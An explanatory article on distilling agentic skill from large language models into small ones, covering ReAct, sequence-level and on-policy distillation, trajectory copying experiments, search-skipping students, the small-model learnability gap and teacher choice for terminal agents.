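# Whether small language models can learn to act as agents, and whether large models handle unforeseen tasks better

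## What agentic competence is, and how small models became fluent

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or gives up.

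The strongest agents run on very large models, which need data-centre hardware. Small models, with up to about 10 billion parameters (10B), run on a laptop or a phone, and they now write fluent prose. Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's work they can learn to do. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that most calls to a model inside an agent are repetitive and narrow, that small models are already good enough to handle them, and that serving a 7B model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one of 70B to 175B. The opposing argument is that large models cope better with tasks their developers never prepared them for. The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different tasks, and test results depend heavily on which tasks are included.

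### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book half an hour with a colleague, Priya, on Thursday after two o'clock, and to invite nobody else. The model can't access the calendar directly, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments: create an event, Thursday, 14:00 to 14:30, invite Priya. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes the request to the calendar and puts the reply into the model's context. The reply is an error, because Priya is busy until three. The model then writes a second call to get Priya's free times, receives a list, books 15:00 and reports the change.

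Tool use is the skill of picking the right function and writing its arguments in the exact format the calendar accepts. Instruction following means that the second attempt still has to be for a half-hour meeting after two with only Priya, even though several messages have followed the original request. Multi-step planning means ordering the steps and, above all, revising the plan when it fails. Here, the model had to work out that it needed information it had not asked for. A weaker model might send the same call again or wrongly report that it had booked the meeting.

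In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave this loop its usual form by letting the model write free text, called thoughts, between its actions. A thought changes nothing in the calendar, but it stays in the context and so influences the next action. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory. They sorted failed trajectories by hand, on questions that need several Wikipedia passages to answer. Reasoning errors, which include repeating the same thoughts and actions without finding a way out, made up 47% of the failures. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. Recovery was therefore a weak point from the start, even for a model with 540B parameters.

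The same work contains an early hint about size. When Yao and colleagues prompted an 8B or 62B model with a few example trajectories, the thought-and-action format did worst of the four they compared. After fine-tuning (further training) on 3,000 successful trajectories, it did best, and the fine-tuned 8B model beat every way of prompting the 62B one. However, the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), examined the prompted version in a text-based household game and attributed its success to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. Even swapping in synonyms could reduce that success.

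Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, put the loop into symbols. At step $t$ the agent has a history, written $h_t$: the task $q$, then everything it has seen and done so far in order, up to the newest observation $o_t$. It draws its next action $a_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$, and the environment returns $o_{t+1}$. Agentic competence is then average performance over many tasks:

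$$\mathrm{Comp}(A;P,E,B)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim P}\left[u\big(q,\tau(A,q,E;B)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory that agent $A$ produces on task $q$ in environment $E$ with budget $B$ (time, tokens or money), and $u$ scores it. $A$ is the whole system, including the harness, so a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Competence is always relative to a distribution of tasks $P$, so calling a 7B model a competent agent has no definite meaning unless we also specify the tasks.

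Papers on small models differ somewhat on which skills matter most. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, emphasizes tool calling, structured output, handling code and data, and controllability, and lists planners among the components that the surrounding system can supply. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for small-model agents, cites an earlier benchmark, AgentBench, in which instruction following and multi-step planning were the main bottlenecks for open models. Correctly formatted calls are probably the easier part to teach, because the format is fixed, whereas the error messages a model has to handle often vary.

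### What counts as small

There is no agreed line between small and large models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one person's agent, which in 2025 covered most models below 10B parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* uses the term mainly for models with 1B to 12B, but extends it to about 20B. A workable division counts models up to about 10B as small and models of roughly 10B to 40B, which fit on a single consumer graphics card, as mid-sized. Large models are too big for such a card and usually have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

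Claims that a model fits on a consumer graphics card generally assume compression. Developers normally store each parameter in 16 bits, and quantization reduces that to 8 or 4 with some loss of quality. Google estimates that loading the 31B model in its open Gemma 4 family takes about 70 GB of memory in 16-bit form and 17.5 GB in 4-bit form. Only the 4-bit version can fit on a consumer card, and the text the agent is working on takes up more memory.

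Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active, because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 26B parameters in total and uses 4B of them per token. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, it runs almost as fast as a 4B model. All 26B must still be held in memory, where they take up 14.4 GB at 4 bits. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), a model built for agents on personal devices, uses a smaller share of its parameters, with 2B active out of 24B. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model used as a teacher for many small models, is far larger. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) gives its size as 671B total and 37B active.

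A model's active parameters mostly determine how much computation each token takes, while its total parameters determine how much memory it needs and how much knowledge it can store. DeepSeek-R1 would count as mid-sized by its active parameters alone, but it needs far more memory than a mid-sized model. Likewise, a good result from a model with 2B active parameters and 24B in total is evidence about mid-sized models, but little evidence of what a model with only 2B parameters can do.

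### Learning from a larger model's text

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They observed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. Shown a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other. A student that learns to match all the teacher's probabilities gets this information as well as the right label.

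In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In a further experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after a correction to a single value that controlled how readily it answered "3". However, the large network had been trained on 3s, and the probabilities it produced for images of other digits carried information about them. The experiment did not test a digit that neither network had seen.

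With language the output is a sequence, and the number of possible sequences is astronomical. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what to do about that for machine translation. Write $q(y\mid x)$ for the teacher's probability of output $y$ given input $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. Ideally the student would minimise

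$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

but the sum runs over every possible output. Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's distribution with one output $\hat y$, the most probable that a search could find. All terms but one then vanish, and because the student writes one token at a time, the remaining term splits into a sum over the $J$ tokens of $\hat y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p_\theta(\hat y_j\mid x,\hat y_{<j}).$$

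This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's text as the examples. At each position, the student receives the input and the teacher's text so far, and the loss is higher when the student assigns a lower probability to the teacher's next token. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum.

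As an approximation it is crude. In one of the translation tasks the chosen output carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. It worked anyway: the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. It also has a practical attraction that matters more now than it did in 2016. The student needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can query a closed commercial model can use it as a teacher, provided its terms allow that. (Current practice usually samples the text from the teacher instead of searching for the most probable version.)

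For agents, the formula is nearly the same, except that the input is the history $h_t$ and the target is the teacher's next thought and action. Luo and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which observations serve as context but are excluded from the loss. The student therefore learns to write the call that follows a calendar error, but not the error message itself. It learns to respond to such errors only if the teacher's trajectories contain them, and a developer who keeps only error-free successes discards those examples. Even a varied collection covers only situations the teacher encountered, whereas a deployed student's own actions lead it into others. One response to this mismatch is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher supervises the student's own attempts.

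### How fluency reached small models

In early 2023, writing coherent English still seemed to require a large model. Models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely keep a text consistent beyond a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether language itself was too hard for models of that size, or whether the many facts and subjects in the usual training text kept them from learning the basics.

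To find out, Eldan and Li narrowed the subject matter of the training text but kept its language natural. They listed about 1,500 basic words, roughly the vocabulary of a child of three or four, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only simple words. Without further instructions, the large models repeat the same few plots, so each request named a random verb, noun and adjective to include, along with random features such as a dialogue or a bad ending. Eldan and Li then trained very small models on the stories. To test them, they wrote about 50 story openings by hand, had each model complete every opening ten times, and had GPT-4 mark the completions out of ten as a teacher would.

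| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model, 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories model, under 10 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories model, tens of millions | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

A model with under 10 million parameters comfortably outscored a version of GPT-2 about eighty times its size. The test favored the small model, because both had to continue the openings of children's stories and GPT-2 had learned from the open web. The judge was also one of the two models that had written the small model's training stories. Neither point overturns the main finding that fluent, consistent text takes very few parameters when the subject matter is narrow enough.

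Grammar levelled off early, while consistency with the story's opening needed wider networks, and creativity was still well short of GPT-4's in the largest models. Eldan and Li also trained models on stories that came with instructions, such as words to include or a plot to follow. Depth mattered for following these instructions. A one-layer model scored 5.81, and a two-layer model of the same width scored 7.97. The test instructions were new but of the same four types as those in training.

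Developers were meanwhile trying a more ambitious shortcut. They fine-tuned open models on conversations with ChatGPT, hoping to come close to its performance, and several claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using base models of 1.5B, 7B and 13B parameters and between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly dialogues that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers blindly compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 held-out prompts, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

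But training on the broad mix of conversations lowered the models' scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. The 13B model fell from 20% to 15% and the 7B model from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More imitation data did not improve results on this benchmark or on the tests of coding and general knowledge, but a larger base model did.

What the imitators had picked up was manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%; a second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first in 83% of cases. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. A crowd worker with a few minutes and no expertise in the subject sees a confident, well-organised reply and has little chance of noticing that it is wrong. (The researchers had also removed coding prompts,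 which crowd workers could not judge reliably.)

The second arm of the same experiment may matter more for agents. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained the models on those alone. Broad imitation had failed, but this narrow kind raised the 13B model from 20% to 27%, closing more than half the gap to ChatGPT, and the 7B model from 17% to 22%. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has, so a real advance needs a better base model. They also conceded that they had tried only simple ways of collecting the data.

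*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a much better result from the same plain loss. A 7B student was fine-tuned on 800,000 samples written by the large model, without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 9.3% for the much larger GPT-4o. A student could evidently learn problem-solving as well as style from a teacher's text when there was enough of it and it spelled out the reasoning. However, these tests covered mathematics, code and science questions, and did not require the student to call tools or recover from failed actions.

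Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, has grown too. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a 1.7B model that was trained on 22 trillion tokens and fits in about 1 GB at 4-bit precision. Models of that size can now write a decent paragraph.

### Trained, held-out and unanticipated tasks

Both 2023 studies found that small models did well on tasks close to their training data, and the imitation study found that they did badly on tasks further away. An agent's tasks also vary in how far they are from its training data. A trained task is one like booking a meeting through a calendar tool that appeared throughout the training data. A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. It may be a new request to the same calendar, or it may involve a different calendar with functions that were not in the training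 data. An unanticipated task is one whose tools, rules or subject the developers neither trained nor tested for, such as booking a room through a company's private system with its own error codes and a rule that visitors may not use the third floor.

A high score on held-out tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the developers held out. New questions in a familiar format test whether the student memorised its examples, while new tools or new kinds of instruction test something closer to what a user with an unusual job needs. Unanticipated tasks are hard to study directly, because once developers put a task in a test, they have anticipated it. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as withheld categories of tools and benchmarks whose questions stay private.

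Success on trained tasks would be enough to justify using small models for much of an agent's work if most of that work really is repetitive and narrow, but it would matter much less if the work often involves new systems and odd requests. Any attempt to teach a small model to act therefore raises the questions of whether agentic skill transfers from the large model to the small one on the tasks it trained on, and whether the small model can then handle tasks that nobody anticipated.

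## Copying a large agent's trajectories into models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

The most direct way to teach a small model to act is to record a larger agent at work and fine-tune the small one on the recordings. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, did this with student models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared them with students of the same sizes trained only on the teacher's written reasoning. The teacher in both cases was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba that is 64 times as large as the smallest student.

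### Why copied reasoning runs out

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a student model on a teacher's worked solutions. It works well for many mathematics problems, as the small students of DeepSeek-R1 showed. But the student has to produce the facts and sums in a solution from its own parameters. A new question usually needs a fact that none of the training solutions mentioned. The teacher may have stored that fact, but a model a tenth of the size often has not, and its training has taught it to write a plausible figure where the teacher wrote a true one. Exact arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers is also hard, because the student must get every digit right by predicting tokens.

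Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about shares. In training, both kinds of student see the teacher work out what $100 invested in Apple in 2010 would be worth by 2020. For one kind, the teacher recalls the share prices and stock splits and writes out the calculation. For the other, it searches for the price history, reads the result and writes a few lines of Python. The test question is about $300 invested in Nvidia in 2015.

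The student that copied reasoning produces a solution with the right layout. It puts the 2015 price at about $20, divides 300 by 20 and gets 10 shares, when the answer is 15. It then adds a four-for-one split in 2019 that never happened and arrives at $5,200. The student that copied the agent searches for Nvidia's price history and splits, reads prices of $20 and $130 with no split in between, and has the Python interpreter do the sum, which comes to $1,950. (The amounts are only illustrative. The teacher's Apple answer applies two splits to a price already adjusted for them, which makes it 28 times too large, and an interpreter can't catch that sort of mistake because it computes whatever formula it receives.)

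In the agent version, the price arrives as an observation, which the training loss leaves out. The student therefore has to learn when to search, what to ask for and how to turn the reply into code, but not Apple's share price itself. The same skills apply to a question about Nvidia.

### From the teacher's attempts to a working student

Kang and colleagues gave the teacher 1,000 hard questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires two Wikipedia passages, and 2,000 problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. At each step the teacher wrote a thought and then a block of Python, and the code's printed output became the observation. The search tool was a Python function that fetched passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the teacher could search and calculate in the same format. The teacher tried each question once, and Kang and colleagues kept only the trajectories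 with correct final answers. This left about 2,000, a tiny fraction of the number the DeepSeek-R1 students learned from.

Working as an agent made the teacher worse at mathematics. It solved 71.1% of the hard MATH training problems when it reasoned in prose and 58.4% when it acted as an agent, although on HotpotQA the agent format raised its accuracy from 40.9% to 59.3%. Kang and colleagues suspect that the agent instructions pull the model away from the prose solutions it had practised in earlier training. Their remedy, the first-thought prefix, has two steps. The teacher first starts an ordinary prose solution, and the opening step of that solution then becomes the start of the agent's first thought:

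$$y_1\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x,I_{\mathrm{CoT}}),\qquad \tau\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_1,I_{\mathrm{agent}}).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability distribution, $I_{\mathrm{CoT}}$ and $I_{\mathrm{agent}}$ are the prose and agent instructions, $y_1$ is the borrowed first step and $\tau$ is the resulting trajectory. The prefix raised the teacher's score to 67.1% on the hard problems. Students need no prefix when they run, because they were trained on trajectories that begin this way.

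Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the ordinary supervised way. They used LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters, and went through the data twice on four data-centre graphics cards.

The students still often wrote code that crashed. Self-consistent action generation deals with this when the student runs. At each step the student writes several randomly varied thoughts and actions (eight in the reported results). The interpreter runs all the actions, and the system discards any that fail and keeps one whose output agrees with the most others. For example, if four attempts to compute the slope of a line produce one crash, one answer of 2 and two answers of 1.5, the system continues from one of the attempts that gave 1.5. If every attempt fails, the system gives the student one of the error messages so it can try to repair its code.

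### Results by size

Each cell below gives two accuracies in percent, first for the student that copied written reasoning and then for the student that copied trajectories, with both additions in place.

| Test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (in domain) | 13.2 → 33.4 | 23.8 → 45.6 | 26.8 → 49.4 | 31.0 → 54.4 |
| MATH (in domain) | 28.6 → 34.4 | 46.4 → 50.6 | 61.8 → 60.2 | 72.6 → 67.8 |
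| Bamboogle | 10.4 → 24.0 | 21.6 → 33.6 | 34.4 → 38.4 | 44.8 → 55.2 |
| MuSiQue | 1.4 → 5.6 | 2.0 → 9.2 | 6.4 → 15.8 | 9.0 → 19.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.8 → 31.2 | 18.4 → 33.6 | 25.0 → 41.0 | 26.8 → 45.2 |
| GSM-Hard | 28.6 → 40.8 | 51.0 → 60.6 | 56.8 → 65.4 | 67.6 → 72.4 |
| AIME | 1.1 → 3.3 | 5.6 → 6.7 | 5.6 → 15.6 | 10.0 → 15.6 |
| OlymMATH | 2.0 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 7.0 | 6.5 → 11.5 |
| Average | 13.6 → 21.9 | 21.3 → 30.5 | 27.7 → 36.6 | 33.5 → 42.7 |

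On average, each agent student with up to 3B parameters beat the reasoning student of the next size up. The 7B agent student came close to its teacher, which averaged 46.0% as an agent.

HotpotQA and MATH count as in domain because the training questions came from the same collections. The other six benchmarks are out of domain, and across them copying trajectories raised scores by 7 to 9 points at every model size. Out of domain here means only that the questions come from new collections. Some are harder (MuSiQue chains three facts together, and AIME and OlymMATH are olympiad-level), but the tools are still the Wikipedia search and the Python interpreter, and the answer is still a short fact or a mathematical result. These are the milder sort of held-out task, and they don't test whether a student can learn to use unfamiliar tools.

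Plain copying accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement, and the extra sampling and better trajectories account for the rest. Without these additions, the agent students averaged 19.2%, 28.0%, 33.6% and 39.9%, from smallest to largest. The 0.5B agent then falls behind the 1.5B reasoning student, and the 1.5B and 3B agents roughly tie with the reasoning students one size larger.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the reasoning students, which had no access to Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues therefore trained another group that received retrieved passages with each question. For the 3B student, this raised HotpotQA accuracy from 26.8% to 40.6%, more than half of the gain from plain trajectory copying, which reached 48.4%. On MuSiQue, accuracy fell from 6.4% to 4.6% with the passages, while plain trajectory copying reached 13.0%. When a question chains three facts, the second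 search often depends on the result of the first, so passages fetched in advance tend to miss what is needed. The comparison with these students is better evidence for agent training than the headline averages, because it isolates the value of choosing a search based on the last result.

The gain from copying also depends on what the student could already do. A 0.5B model scored under 2% on average when it was only prompted to act as an agent, and 19.2% after plain copying. The 7B model already scored 36.5% when prompted, higher than the 7B reasoning student, and copying added only about three points. For the smallest students, then, most of the gain came from learning to run the agent loop at all.

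MATH is the exception in the table: the 3B and 7B agents did worse on it than the reasoning students. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen2.5 models' heavy earlier training on similar problems in prose. Code is also poorly suited to some problems. When asked for the angle whose sine is −1/2, the 3B agent correctly computed −0.5236, but then had to convert the decimal into an exact multiple of π and wrote 5π/6. Written reasoning reached the right answer, −π/6. On AIME, the agents and reasoning students at the two smallest sizes differ by only one or two problems out of 90.

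### Small agents guess when they should search

As a side effect, the first-thought prefix led students to search less often across the factual tests. One test question asks who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. A student trained without the prefix searched for the founder of geometry, then for where Euclid lived, then for who founded Alexandria, and answered Alexander the Great. A student trained with it correctly named Euclid from memory, then searched for where he lived. That search returned Euclid, Ohio, so the student looked up who founded that city and answered Moses Cleaveland, a surveyor. Smaller students also searched less than larger ones, and tended to stick with the first document they found even when it lacked the answer.

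The opposite should happen, because a model that stores fewer facts has more need to look them up. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, examined the problem in the newer Qwen3 models. They copied successful trajectories from a 32B teacher into a 1.7B student, using 18,000 HotpotQA questions. The student's score for word overlap with the correct answer rose only from 42.3 to 47.9 out of 100, while the teacher scored 60.3. The student searched 1.89 times per question, against the teacher's 3.02. The gain is much smaller than the ones Kang and colleagues found on HotpotQA, probably in large part because Liu and colleagues started from a small model that could already work as a search agent when prompted.

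Their explanation is that the teacher's trajectories depend on the teacher's memory. A 32B model may skip a search because it already knows the fact. The student learns to skip the search at the same point, but doesn't know the fact and makes one up. To test whether finding the evidence was the main difficulty, Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave the untuned 1.7B model the evidence the teacher had found. It scored 74.7, compared with 47.9 for the student trained on the teacher's trajectories. This comparison overstates the benefit of supplying the evidence, because the test included only questions that the teacher's evidence was enough to answer.

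The fix Liu and colleagues tried supports the explanation more strongly. They kept only trajectories in which the teacher searched for every piece of information, and dropped any containing phrases such as "I remember". Trained on these, the 1.7B student scored 57.6 on HotpotQA, about level with an untuned 8B model at 58.2. On Bamboogle it scored 70.6, against 53.2 after ordinary copying. When a tenth of the search results were replaced with failures, the ordinary student lost about 12 points and the always-search students about two. But searching every time can't make up for weak searches or for losing track of a long investigation. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder test of finding obscure information, the student scored about 10 with either kind of training, while the 8B model scored 16 and the 32B model 21.

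A small model that searches only when unsure may skip searches it needs. Liu and colleagues measured how confident each model was about each search query, then made it answer from memory the queries it was most confident about. Skipping the top 10% of searches lowered the 32B model's score by 0.6 points. For the 1.7B student, skipping the top 5% lowered the score by 4.8 points, and skipping the top 10% lowered it by 15. So even the queries the student was most confident about included many it couldn't answer from memory.

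Students can also get stuck in unproductive loops. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) examines HotpotQA questions on which this happened to 1.7B and 4B students trained by ordinary copying, and proposes a form of distillation that helps them break out. Part of the cause is probably that offline copying trains students on the situations the teacher encountered, which differ from the ones they encounter themselves.

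### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student in mathematics. They fine-tuned students of many sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 problems and averaged each student's scores over five tests. They compared long, reflective solutions with short ones, both written by 32B models. They also compared solutions from a 72B teacher with solutions from a 3B teacher.

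| Qwen2.5 student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The long-solution gap, $\Delta_{\mathrm{Long}}=P_{\mathrm{Long}}-P_{\mathrm{Short}}$, is the student's score after training on long solutions minus its score after training on short ones. It is negative up to 3B and positive from 7B, and for students from Meta's Llama family it changes sign between 3B and 8B. The result for teacher size is weaker, since the differences at 1.5B and 3B are under one point. *Small* also has a narrower meaning here than in most of the debate about agents, where a 7B model would count as small. *Agentic Large Language Models*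 (2026) still lists the gap as a consideration in choosing a teacher.

The gap depends on more than parameter count. It was smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for a general 1.5B model, so limited knowledge of the subject is probably part of the cause. A 3B student trained on one long solution for every four short ones averaged 45.9, better than with either kind alone.

Scaling laws describe a similar effect more exactly, for a different kind of training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students from scratch to match a teacher's token probabilities on ordinary web text, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured loss on unseen text, where lower is better, and found that the student's loss $L_S$ follows

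$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by learning from the text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

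The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, which reduces the penalty. A better teacher has a lower loss, but its predictions are harder to match, which raises the two factors in front of that bracket. Past a certain point, the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so the student gets worse. Because the penalty is smaller for a larger student, its best teacher has a lower loss. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small, well-trained teacher produces as good a student as a large, poorly trained one with the same loss.

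The fitted formula predicts loss to within about 1%, but developers can't use it to pick a teacher for an agent. The students in these experiments were trained on full probabilities over billions of tokens, while Kang and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 sampled texts, and loss on web text is very different from success at a task. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training matches or beats distillation once there is enough data and computation. Agent developers rarely have enough data for that, since the web has plenty of prose but very few complete records of tool use.

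In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on agents by training student models to work at a computer's command line. Four teachers each supplied 8,100 successful trajectories on the same tasks and in the same harness. The scores below are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

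| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trajectory | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The strongest agent was the worst teacher at both sizes. Student size alone can't explain this, because 32B students in the mathematics experiments benefited from the larger teacher. The proposed explanation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 inspected the relevant file or folder before acting more often than Claude did (before 13.4% of its actions, against 2.5%). When the researchers removed those inspections from the training loss, the 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%, while removing the same number of turns at random lowered it by only 1.5 points. Longer trajectories and practice at recovering from errors don't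 seem to account for the difference. DeepSeek's longest successful attempts contained more errors than its shortest ones at the same tasks, and students trained on the longest did slightly worse.

This looks like the same problem Liu and colleagues found in search. A strong agent can often act correctly without checking, so its trajectories leave out steps that a weaker model needs.

### Students inherit their teacher's tool habits

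Students also pick up habits unrelated to success. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such habits in simulated customer-service tasks. Models that solve the same task will share some tool calls because the task requires them, so the researchers excluded every tool that all the successful models used and compared choices among the rest. In one exchange of goods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first tried to find the customer by email, which the task didn't require, while GPT-5 searched by name and postcode from the start. The researchers' full similarity score combines these optional choices with habits such as checking a record after changing it and reusing earlier results.

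To see whether copying transmits such habits, they fine-tuned a 14B model on 200 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a measure of optional habits that runs from 0 to 1, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, whose trajectories were not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A cruder measure that compared whole sequences of tool calls did not distinguish the teacher, because similarity to both models rose, as one would expect if the student had simply become better at the tasks. This is a single experiment with one mid-sized student, but the change is large for 200 examples.

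An unnecessary email lookup does little harm, but a small model can also copy the teacher's habit of skipping a search or a file check. Filtering trajectories by their final answer won't remove this habit, because the teacher still got the right answer when it took the shortcut.

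## Correcting a small agent on its own attempts

A student that skips a search and acts on a made-up fact must continue from a situation its teacher never encountered. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The task is to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet, and an agent can heat only what it is holding. Every student in the comparison put the cup in the microwave and then tried to heat it while holding nothing. All but one then repeated useless actions until they ran out of steps.

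### From the teacher's situations to the student's

Rare mistakes add up over a long task. An agent that goes wrong on 2% of its steps makes at least one mistake in about 45% of its 30-step attempts, because $1-0.98^{30}\approx0.45$. After that mistake, its history is unlike anything in its training data, so its error rate probably rises above 2%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem by its usual name, exposure bias. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares copying trajectories to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but the positions are ones a novice rarely reaches.

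The fine-tuning loss averages only over histories the teacher reached, so it contains no term for a history that only the student reaches. On-policy distillation fills this gap by having the teacher judge each token of the student's own attempts ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's rule for choosing actions). Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

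Here $y_t$ is a token the student wrote, $s_t$ is everything before it, including tool results, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the student gave a token probability 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03. The difference is $\log 20$, or about 3, and training makes that token less likely. If the student gave 0.3 and the teacher 0.6, the difference is about −0.7, and training makes the token more likely. Averaged over every token the student might have written at that position, the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

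$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v\mid s_t)}.$$

The divergence is called "reverse" because it is weighted by the student's probabilities. Copying penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher would write, whereas the reverse divergence penalises it for writing things the teacher wouldn't. A small student that can't reproduce all of its teacher's approaches can therefore settle on one it can manage. Many implementations score only the token the student wrote, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sums over every possible token because this makes training steadier. Either way, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, which normally rules out using closed commercial models as teachers.

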